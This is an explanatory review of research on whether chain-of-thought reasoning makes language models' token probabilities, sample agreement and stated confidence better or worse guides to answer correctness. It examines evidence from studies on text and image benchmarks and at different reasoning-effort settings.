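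Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested how well models' answer probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 80.8% to 91.6% but lowered its AUROC from 80.0% to 76.1%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.4% and AUROC fell from 71.8% to 64.2%. The Llama 3.1 accuracies are surprisingly high for a model of that size, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact amount.

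AUROC also fell on the other two benchmarks, though not always by a convincing margin. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Llama's AUROC fell from 86.0% to 77.4%, but the model got only about 27 of the 1,172 questions wrong after reasoning. With so few errors, chance could explain the drop. On MMLU, the model still made about 1,180 errors after reasoning, so chance is an unlikely explanation there.

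Even there, the errors that remain after reasoning may be harder to spot than the ones it corrects. Ruling that out would require an experiment that keeps the answers fixed and changes only the text before them.

### How one line of reasoning fixes the answer

There is a mathematical reason to expect the inflation. A model that reasons could write many different texts in response to the same question, and they may lead to different answers. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, express the model's overall confidence in an answer as an average over all of those texts:

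$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer and $r$ is a reasoning text. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Answer-token probability uses a single term, $P(a \mid q, r)$, for the one text the model wrote. The conclusion is usually settled by the end of that text, so the model mostly just copies it.

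Suppose a model writes ten reasoning texts for one question. Six end in answer A and four in answer B, and each time the model gives the answer it has reached a probability of 0.98. Answer-token probability reads 0.98 whichever text the user sees. Agreement across the samples reads 0.6. If the remaining 0.02 always goes to the other answer, the average over texts for A is

$$0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.596$$

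which is almost exactly the agreement score. If A is correct, a user who asks once has a 40% chance of getting the wrong answer with 98% confidence attached. The token probability would also be useless for telling the two cases apart, since it is the same in both.

The example is not a special case. Let the model write a text and then draw its answer at random from the probabilities that follow. On average, the single-text probability of that answer exceeds its probability averaged over texts by

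$$\sum_a \operatorname{Var}_r\bigl[P(a \mid q, r)\bigr]$$

A variance cannot be negative, so the single-text figure is higher on average whenever different texts favour different answers. In the example, the two averages are 0.96 and 0.52. The gap disappears only if the choice of text does not affect the answer.

This result describes the gap between two confidence figures, but whether a model is overconfident also depends on its accuracy. If its reasoning were sound 98% of the time, a confidence of 0.98 would be well calibrated. The average over reasoning texts is also not the same as the probability a model gives when it answers directly, because the two prompts can lead to different answers.

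How early the reasoning settles the answer seems to depend on the task. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer through each step of the reasoning and found that it hardly moved after a certain point, even though the text went on hedging and rechecking. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined a model's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images. Before any reasoning, the right option was slightly ahead on average, but by the end of the first quarter of the text the wrong option had taken the lead, and it stayed ahead to the end. That pattern comes only from questions the model got wrong. In arithmetic, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that the model usually didn't consistently favour the correct answer until near the end of its reasoning. In each case, the reasoning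 settles the answer before the model writes the one that researchers score.

In one case from Fu and colleagues, a model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. It wrote that all four were symptoms, including bradycardia, and then correctly chose bradycardia. The probability of that answer was about 10 points higher than when the model answered directly, although its reasoning had contradicted the choice. So a conclusion already reached in the text cannot explain every rise in probability. In another case, a coherent but mistaken argument led to a wrong answer with a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% for correct reasoning elsewhere. Token probabilities can therefore still carry some information about correctness, but within a narrow range near 100%.

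### Testing the explanation on questions about images

Welch and colleagues tested the explanation in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They ran four models with and without chain-of-thought prompts on four benchmarks. OK-VQA requires general knowledge, MathVista and MMMU-Pro-Vision require several steps of reasoning, and Oxford-IIIT Pet requires only identifying the breed of a cat or dog. They also compared one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, with a reasoning model built on the same base.

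Their main measure is the Prediction Rejection Ratio (PRR), which measures how fast the error rate falls among the remaining answers as a model's answers are discarded one at a time, starting with the least confident. A PRR of 1 means the error rate falls as fast as it would if every wrong answer were discarded first. A PRR of 0 is no better than discarding answers at random, and a negative value is worse. Like AUROC, PRR depends only on how the confidences rank the answers.

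| Benchmark | Token probability: direct | Token probability: chain-of-thought | Token probability: reasoning model | Agreement: direct | Agreement: chain-of-thought | Agreement: reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
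| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, chain-of-thought cut the PRR of token probability by about half or more on every benchmark, including MathVista, where it raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%. The reasoning-trained version reached 80.3% on MathVista, but its token probabilities were almost useless for finding its mistakes. Across four models and four benchmarks, chain-of-thought lowered the PRR of token probability in all 16 pairings and worsened ECE in 13.

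On MathVista, the probability of the model's eventual answer rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Fu and colleagues found a larger rise for wrong answers, but they tested different models and tasks, and their result is more susceptible to the ceiling effect. If every answer's probability had risen equally, the ranking would not have changed, so the rise must also have varied between answers for reasons unrelated to correctness.

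One reason reasoning inflates confidence is that it repeats the answer. The more often the reasoning mentioned the final answer, the higher the probability the model assigned to its tokens, even among wrong answers. Length does not explain this, because longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence.

Welch and colleagues then took the reasoning Qwen3-VL-8B had already written, masked each mention of the final answer, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

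| PRR of token probability | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Chain-of-thought, answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Chain-of-thought, random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer recovered about 94% of the lost PRR, while random masking recovered much less. The answers and their accuracy stayed the same, so the recovery cannot be explained by the remaining errors being harder. This is the best evidence that the text before the answer lowers PRR.

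On MathVista, masking recovered only about a fifth of the loss. A calculation can determine its result without stating it. For example, the next token after "7 + 5 =" is hardly in doubt. Random masking also did more harm on MathVista, perhaps because it removed numbers the solution needed. The masking result therefore supports the mechanism strongly for short factual answers but only partly for mathematics.

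A smaller experiment, on 200 MathVista questions, shows an extreme case. The researchers asked the model to reason and answer repeatedly in the same conversation, with its earlier answers still visible. After one round, the probability of the answer rose almost to 1 and stayed there, without a matching gain in accuracy.

### Agreement holds up better

Averaging over several texts should avoid much of this problem, because each text can reach a different conclusion. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a way to raise accuracy. They sampled 40 reasoning texts for each question and took the most common answer, which lifted the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the per-token probability of its text gave about the same accuracy, 74.1%, because the model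 assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

In the tests by Welch and colleagues, reasoning improved the PRR of agreement in all 12 pairings outside the pet benchmark and the ECE of agreement in all 16 pairings. On the pet benchmark, PRR fell in all four models. Agreement is also 1.0 when all ten texts end in the same wrong answer, a problem that more samples cannot remove.

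"Robust" here means only that agreement remains informative after reasoning. In 13 of the 16 pairings, agreement among ten reasoned answers still had a lower PRR than the token probability of one direct answer. The mistakes left after reasoning may be harder to rank, and on difficult benchmarks the higher accuracy can outweigh the worse ranking. But a user who mainly wants to know which simple answers to distrust may do better, and spend less, by skipping the reasoning and using token probabilities.

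Li and colleagues found a similar advantage for agreement in nine text-only models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On GSM8K, answer-token probability after reasoning had an average ECE of 48.4%, compared with 28.9% for agreement among five samples. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the figures were 43.7% and 15.8%. The researchers selected answers so that half were right and half wrong, so a model certain of every answer would score 50%, very close to the GSM8K result for answer-token probability. This selection also exaggerates the error a user would see. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 98% confident would be off by 8 points in ordinary use, but by 48 points on the selected answers.

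Agreement between sampled answers may also need more samples than a user is willing to pay for. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, found that with few samples, agreement was worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Combining the two signals from two samples worked better than using either one alone with many more samples.

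### What happens to hallucination detectors

Many detectors for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported, use the same signals as confidence measures. After their multiple-choice tests, Cheng and colleagues tested eight hallucination detectors on three sets of factual questions and a news summarisation task, using four models and three kinds of chain-of-thought prompt. They used two rules for deciding whether an answer was correct, one that matched the wording of a reference answer and one that compared meaning.

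They report that AUROC fell in 440 of 768 set-ups, or 57%. Their results tables contain no stated-confidence scores for the summarisation task or for the DeepSeek model, which leaves 726 comparisons and brings the share to 61%. The detectors differed widely:

| Detector | What it uses | Comparisons in which AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Certainty | The model's stated confidence | 42 of 54 |
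| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | The model's own check of its answer against other samples | 68 of 96 |
| Sharpness | How concentrated the model's internal activity is | 68 of 96 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 64 of 96 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Contradictions between samples | 56 of 96 |
| Hidden Score | Internal activity | 53 of 96 |
| EigenScore | Spread of meaning across samples | 48 of 96 |
| Attention Score | Which parts of the text the model draws on | 41 of 96 |

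The counts only weakly support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that detectors based on consistency are more robust. EigenScore got worse in half the cases, SelfCheckGPT-NLI got worse in most, and the detector with the fewest declines does not use consistency.

How much reasoning appears to harm hallucination detectors depends a good deal on the rule for judging answers correct. Perplexity did worse with reasoning in 41 of 48 comparisons when the researchers matched wording, but in only 23 of 48 when they compared meaning. Across all detectors except Verbalized Certainty, the shares were 66% and 53%. The two rules can give very different results. With chain-of-thought, Llama 3.1 8B got 36.6% of the questions from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, right by wording and 77.4% by meaning. If the wording rule marks good answers as wrong, a detector that rightly trusts them gets a lower score.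 Under the more lenient meaning rule, detectors did worse with reasoning only slightly more than half the time, which is weak evidence that reasoning hides hallucinations in general, though it may still hide them from particular detectors.

A better detector might look for weak steps in the reasoning. In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish uncertainty about a question from uncertainty about one attempt to answer it. To estimate the second, they count the tokens at which two models' next-token predictions differ strongly. Across eight models and several mathematics benchmarks, this count gave an average ECE of 13.0%, compared with 32.7% to 42.4% for standard scores based on token probabilities over the whole text.

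### What models say about their own certainty

Most chatbot users never see the model's token probabilities, only what it writes about its own certainty. There is less evidence about this stated certainty than about token probabilities, and it is more mixed.

The most unfavourable results come from the stated-confidence detector in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. Its AUROC fell in 42 of 54 comparisons. It made little difference whether answers were judged correct by wording (22 declines in 27 comparisons) or by meaning (20 in 27). The choice of model mattered more, with declines in 34 of 36 comparisons for the two Llama models but only 8 of 18 for Mistral 7B.

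In one example, a model asked for Walter Matthau's first film gave a wrong answer with a stated certainty of 0.2. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it was still wrong, but it cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" and gave a certainty of 1.0. A lower AUROC does not show that such jumps are typical, because AUROC can fall without any rise in average confidence.

Welch and colleagues found more mixed results for self-reported confidence, their yes-or-no self-check. Reasoning improved its ECE in 10 of 16 model-dataset pairings, including all four models on MathVista and MMMU-Pro-Vision, where the questions take several steps, but worsened it for all four on OK-VQA. The chain-of-thought version also told the model to reason about its confidence before replying, so the results combine the effects of reasoning about the question and reasoning about the answer. And since the model's "yes"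 depends on the reasoning before it, that reasoning could inflate confidence in the "yes" as it could in any other answer.

Mei and colleagues found that deeper reasoning raised reasoning models' stated confidence in answers that stayed wrong. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the choice of measurement can decide whether stated confidence or token probability looks better, even when the answers are identical. The two signals are not interchangeable. In the tests on images, reasoning raised token probabilities for both right and wrong answers, while the self-check showed no systematic rise.

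## The case that exploratory reasoning improves stated confidence

Most of the evidence that reasoning inflates confidence comes from measuring the probability models assign to their answer tokens. The accuracy of stated confidence depends more on how a model reasons. With early chain-of-thought prompts, models stated near-certainty about most answers, whereas the confidence reasoning models state matches their accuracy more closely.

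### Chain-of-thought prompts in 2023

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked GPT-3.5 for an answer and a percentage confidence, with and without an instruction to analyse the question step by step. All figures are percentages:

| Dataset | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, chain-of-thought | ECE, direct | ECE, chain-of-thought | AUROC, direct | AUROC, chain-of-thought |
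|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28 | 80.3 | 66 | 10 | 65 | 55 |
| Date Understanding | 47 | 73.2 | 48 | 23 | 65 | 57 |
| StrategyQA | 65.8 | 67.9 | 26 | 22 | 53 | 60 |
| Professional Law | 45.5 | 51.7 | 44 | 37 | 50 | 49 |
| Business Ethics | 67 | 61 | 23 | 30 | 55 | 56 |

Calibration improved on four of the five datasets, but AUROC, which measures discrimination, rose on only two and fell on three. It stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. The fall on Date Understanding is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives the direct AUROC as 57%.

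On every dataset, ECE moved by nearly the same amount as accuracy, in the opposite direction, which is what happens when stated confidence hardly changes. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 52 points and ECE fell by 56. On Business Ethics, accuracy fell by 6 points and ECE rose by 7. Adding ECE to accuracy, as with CLAMBER, puts GPT-3.5's average stated confidence between 90% and 95% without reasoning and between 89% and 96% with it.

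In an extreme case, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought got 93.6% of GSM8K questions right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence could not help identify the wrong answers.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested factual questions, where reasoning has less effect on accuracy. Their closest comparison uses two messages. In the first, ChatGPT gives its best guess, with or without a step-by-step explanation before it. In the second, it states the probability that the guess is correct. A further version asks for four guesses and a probability for each. The table shows the ECE:

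| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| One guess after an explanation | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Four guesses | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |

The explanation lowered ECE by only one or two hundredths. When the researchers rescaled each method's confidences to fit the data as well as possible, the version with the explanation had the higher ECE on all three datasets. They concluded that chain-of-thought does not improve the calibration of stated confidence. The prompt asked for only a one-sentence explanation, so this was a modest test of reasoning.

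Tian and colleagues reported an "AUC" that tracks accuracy as a user accepts more answers, starting with the most confident. Unlike AUROC, which they did not report, this measure rises with accuracy as well as with discrimination. With the explanation, it fell on TriviaQA, barely changed on SciQ and rose on TruthfulQA.

Asking for four guesses helped much more. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before answering. When Xiong and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, ECE fell from 66% to 19.6%, although accuracy was only 22.8%, lower than with the direct prompt. Average confidence fell from roughly 94% to at most about 42%, since it cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. Chain-of-thought had not made the model less certain. AUROC was also higher than with the direct prompt on four of the five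 datasets.

### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Reasoning models consider alternatives without being asked. Yoon and colleagues compared six of them with ordinary models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two test factual knowledge: TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which includes only questions with one clear reading. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two difficult multiple-choice benchmarks.

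Every model received the same prompt, which asked it to work out an answer step by step, assess its confidence in that answer, and choose one of ten confidence bands. The ordinary models therefore used chain-of-thought too, and the experiment compares two kinds of reasoning. These are the results for four of the reasoning models, each listed below its ordinary counterpart:

| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
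|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (ordinary) | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview | 0.738 | 0.052 | 0.795 | 0.470 | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| GLM-4 (ordinary) | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (ordinary) | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
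| EXAONE-Deep | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.743 |

On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen was only slightly more accurate than Qwen2.5-Instruct, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was about a third as large. Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range of bands, and when its stated confidence was above 60%, it closely matched its accuracy.

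The NonambigQA results are more informative because all four reasoning models were less accurate there than their counterparts. With the same confidence, they would have had a higher ECE. Their ECE was lower, so they must have been less confident. Adding ECE to accuracy, as before, suggests that average confidence was about 81% for Qwen2.5-Instruct and 69% for R1-Distill-Qwen, and about 89% for GLM-4 and 78% for GLM-Z1. In the 2023 tests, the gap between confidence and accuracy had narrowed because accuracy rose while confidence stayed the same.

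Reasoning improved discrimination less reliably than calibration. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA comparison on five resampled sets of questions, ECE averaged 0.051 for R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.100 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, a difference several times the variation between sets. The AUROCs were 0.789 and 0.774, a difference smaller than the variation between sets. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, reasoning cut ECE from 0.431 to 0.245 but raised AUROC only from 0.522 to 0.537. Stated confidence there was less exaggerated but would still give a user almost no help in finding the errors.

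### How many of the 36 comparisons hold up

In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their study, Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 pairs of model and dataset. They counted a pair only if ECE, Brier score and AUROC all improved. The exact count is unreliable because the results tables give two models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, identical scores to three decimal places on all six datasets. One set must be a copy of the other. Qwen3's accuracy on TriviaQA was 74.2% in two follow-up tests but 76.8% in the main results, so the duplicated scores may belong to QwQ.

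The researchers also list only the three exceptions in which AUROC got worse. They omit a fourth, in which the reasoning model had worse ECE. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen scored 0.105 and Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 0.094. Excluding the two models that share scores leaves 24 settings. Reasoning improved all three measures in 20 of them and the Brier score in all 24, so the general result still holds.

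The copying error affects the Qwen3 comparison, which is especially useful because the same model can reason in either style. The other pairs consist of separately trained models, which may differ in more than their reasoning. But one follow-up test, in which models chose among verbal labels such as "Almost certain" without seeing the matching percentages, has separate scores for Qwen3's two modes. On TriviaQA, the thinking mode lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. Both modes used the same parameters, so the difference came from the reasoning.

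In another follow-up, the models had to give a bare probability, such as 0.95, and most of the calibration benefit disappeared. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.184, compared with 0.195 for Qwen2.5-Instruct. On NonambigQA, only one of four reasoning models had a lower ECE than its counterpart. However, the reasoning models' AUROC was higher in all eight comparisons, by 5 to 15 points. They were still better at ranking their answers, but the probabilities they gave were too high. A user with some checked answers could use those answers to adjust the probabilities.

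### Cutting the reasoning short

If reasoning improves stated confidence, the improvement should appear gradually over the course of the reasoning. Yoon and colleagues tested this by giving the model the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its own reasoning, ending the reasoning there, and collecting an answer and a stated confidence. They used the two factual datasets, where accuracy changes little as the model reasons.

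On one question, about which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, R1-Distill-Qwen's answer was correctly Cleisthenes at every point, but its confidence changed. Confidence rose when the reasoning included Cleisthenes's creation of the council, fell when it turned to Pericles, and rose again once it had ruled him out. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, by contrast, the token probabilities settled before the hedging ended.

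Across the datasets, the reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as their reasoning progressed. On TriviaQA, each further tenth of the reasoning lowered R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE by about 0.007 and raised its AUROC by about 0.008. The trends were statistically significant for every reasoning model and measure except Qwen3's ECE.

The ordinary models did not improve in this way. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best with no reasoning and had worsened by the end of their reasoning. For these models, the result agrees with the case against chain-of-thought, because the steps they wrote before answering made their stated confidence a worse guide to whether the answer was correct.

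Measuring improvement from answers given with no reasoning may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. Developers train reasoning models to reason before they answer, so answering without reasoning is unfamiliar to them, and some of the early improvement could come from letting them work as they were trained to. That would not explain why calibration kept improving later in the reasoning.

### Removing the alternatives and the backtracking

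To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues removed one component at a time from the texts R1-Distill-Qwen had written, gave the edited text back to the model, and again collected its answer and confidence.

The first edit cut the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence. For the second, GPT-4.1 removed hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" but kept the reasoning steps. For the third, GPT-4.1 removed the alternatives and the backtracking, leaving only the steps that led directly to the answer.

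| Reasoning given to the model | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

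Removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning raised expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning. Accuracy was 72.7% with the original reasoning and 73.1% with the edited version, so the change in ECE came from confidence. On both datasets, the edited reasoning still gave a higher AUROC than no reasoning, meaning that confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

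However, the third edit also removed hedging phrases, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to delete expressions of uncertainty. The fairer test of exploration is to compare the third edit with the second. On TriviaQA, removing the hedges raised ECE by 0.067, and removing the alternatives and backtracking as well added another 0.052. On NonambigQA, the increases were 0.067 and 0.079. The loss of exploration and the loss of hedging therefore each account for roughly half of the total increase in ECE.

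Removing the hedges and removing the alternatives had opposite effects on discrimination. Removing the hedges alone raised AUROC to 0.837 on TriviaQA. The model then stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time, and its answers at 95% were mostly right while those at 65% were mostly wrong. Removing the alternatives as well lowered AUROC to 0.734. The hedges seem to have kept overall confidence down, while exploring alternatives seems to have helped the model identify which answers deserved more confidence.

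The third edit also made the text much shorter, so length may be a confounder. In one example, the model originally considered Sweden and Norway as the home of the Order of the Elephant before settling on Denmark, but the edited version mentions only the link with Denmark. Length alone is unlikely to explain the result, since forcing the models to reason for longer did not reliably improve their calibration.

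A model might backtrack because it is already unsure, so backtracking could be a result of well-judged doubt rather than its cause. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how a model's internal confidence influences its tendency to backtrack. The editing experiment shows that influence also runs the other way, because changing the text changed the stated confidence while the model and the questions stayed the same.

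### Arguing for an answer and testing it

These results suggest why reasoning helps in some studies and harms in others. One-directional reasoning produces only support for an answer, which gives the model little basis for lowering its stated confidence. Exploratory reasoning also includes a search for reasons to reject the answer.

Suppose a model must choose between answers A and B and starts with no preference. It can recall four facts, each of which doubles the odds of the answer it supports. On the first question, three facts support A and one supports B:

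$$\text{all four facts: } \frac{2^3}{2^1} = 4 \text{ to } 1 = 80\% \qquad \text{only those for A: } 2^3 = 8 \text{ to } 1 \approx 89\%$$

On the second question, two facts support each answer:

$$\text{all four facts: } \frac{2^2}{2^2} = 1 \text{ to } 1 = 50\% \qquad \text{only those for A: } 2^2 = 4 \text{ to } 1 = 80\%$$

One-sided reasoning raises confidence on both questions, but much more on the second, where the model has less reason to be sure. The difference in confidence between the two questions shrinks from 30 points to 9. Calibration and discrimination both get worse, as they did when Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives.

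The Walter Matthau example from Cheng and colleagues, in which the model cited sources for a wrong answer, fits this account. Yoon and colleagues also found that even models not trained to reason at length became better calibrated when shown examples of exploratory reasoning.

Listing alternatives may not be enough. Yoon and colleagues asked their ordinary models for four guesses with a confidence for each, the method that had helped GPT-3.5. ECE was higher than with the usual prompt in all eight comparisons. A model can name three other answers without reasoning carefully about any of them. However, the usual prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison differs from the one in 2023.

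The distinction between one-directional and exploratory reasoning only partly reconciles the two cases, because the studies also measured different signals. Token probabilities were also uninformative for the reasoning model that Welch and colleagues tested on MathVista. These probabilities come after the reasoning has reached its conclusion, but any doubts along the way are still in the text, and a model can use them when asked for its confidence. Exploration can therefore improve stated confidence while token probability stays inflated.

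### How far the result extends

The main results come from models with about 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. In a smaller test of other sizes, Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with model size. This is encouraging, but it does not establish what happens in much larger models.

The procedure also differed from ordinary use. R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely assessed their confidence while reasoning, even when prompted to, so the researchers inserted a sentence that started the assessment and let the model continue. The editing experiment suggests that this added step was not decisive, since removing it raised ECE on TriviaQA only from 0.042 to 0.063. Giving ordinary models a separate turn to assess their confidence did not close the gap either.

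A more practical limit is that R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated a confidence below 55%, so it could mark an answer as doubtful but hardly ever as probably wrong. It got fewer than half of the NonambigQA questions right, so it was bound to be overconfident on that dataset.

Two other studies support the main finding. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma tested a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. It was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then rated its confidence, but forcing it to reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more useful, even on simple factual questions. They suggest that long reasoning lets the model explore the range of answers it might give, as a researcher does by sampling many responses. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence tracked correctness more closely in reasoning models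 than in ordinary ones. Multiples of 5% made up 61.1% of the reasoning models' stated confidences, compared with 91.4% for ordinary chat models. But on a task with graded difficulty, the models tested became more overconfident as the questions got harder.

Reasoning that looks exploratory does not guarantee a better answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models and found that training models to think at length made them correct themselves, test hypotheses and admit uncertainty more often. But these were not the behaviours most closely associated with right answers, and admitted uncertainty often had no association with correctness or a negative one. A negative association is useful to users because it means the model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. Where there is no association, a word like "maybe" does not help users judge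 whether the answer is right.

Recent commercial models can still become more confident without good reason. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they solved a problem. The later estimates were often better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On logic problems, though, Claude's estimates got worse in both respects, with calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, falling from 0.767 to 0.695.

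## Whether longer reasoning helps or harms calibration

Users rarely control how a model reasons, but many services let them choose how much. People usually pay for a larger reasoning budget to get more right answers. Its effect on calibration depends on two quantities that can move separately. Since the signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, a change of budget alters it by

$$\Delta\text{Gap} = \Delta\text{Confidence} - \Delta\text{Accuracy}$$

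An overconfident model becomes less so if its accuracy rises faster than its confidence, and more so if its confidence rises faster.

### Three levels of effort in two models

Mei and colleagues tested two reasoning models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at low, medium and high effort. OpenAI offers these three settings for o3-mini, but Claude takes a token limit instead, so the researchers estimated how many tokens each setting represented and set Claude's limit to match. The models answered questions from five benchmarks and stated their confidence.

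On average across the two models, more reasoning improved accuracy and calibration. The paper's abstract, however, reports that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". Both statements have support because the benchmarks differed.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, neither measure changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and a model that never learned them can't work them out by reasoning longer.

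The GPQA result is less favourable to reasoning than it looks, because confidence probably rose on GPQA as well as on SimpleQA, and on GPQA accuracy rose by more. If the models were overconfident throughout, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so the 10.8-point gain in accuracy would have lowered ECE by the same amount had confidence stayed the same. ECE fell by about half that, so mean confidence must have risen by about 5 points.

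Mei and colleagues also found that ECE tended to be higher on benchmarks where accuracy was lower. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude. A model that states much the same confidence on easy and hard questions would produce this pattern. More reasoning improves such a model's calibration only by making it right more often.

At higher effort, the models also gave more answers with confidence between 85% and 100%, and within some bands, such as 90% to 95%, a smaller share of those answers were right. Someone who had learned how far to trust "90%" at low effort would therefore trust it too much at high effort. The comparison is imperfect because the models followed the required answer format less often as effort increased, especially on GPQA, so the scored questions were not exactly the same at each level.

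Mei and colleagues also tested whether prompt wording affects models that reason without being asked. They gave four reasoning models a plain request for an answer and a confidence, a chain-of-thought prompt, a prompt asking for a confidence at every step, and a prompt asking for five guesses. On average, the choice of prompt made little difference to accuracy or calibration, although Claude did worse on both when asked for five guesses. Telling a model to think step by step adds little when it is already trained to do so. For these models, changing the effort setting is closer to CLAMBER's comparison of prompts with and without reasoning.

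### Questions the models never got right

The strongest evidence of harm in this experiment comes from questions that a model answered wrongly at all three levels of effort. On these questions, ECE rose between low and high effort by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude.

ECE has an unusually simple meaning here. Every answer is wrong, so accuracy is zero in every bin, and the formula reduces to

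$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|0 - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

which is just mean confidence. In other words, o3-mini became 7 points more confident in its wrong answers.

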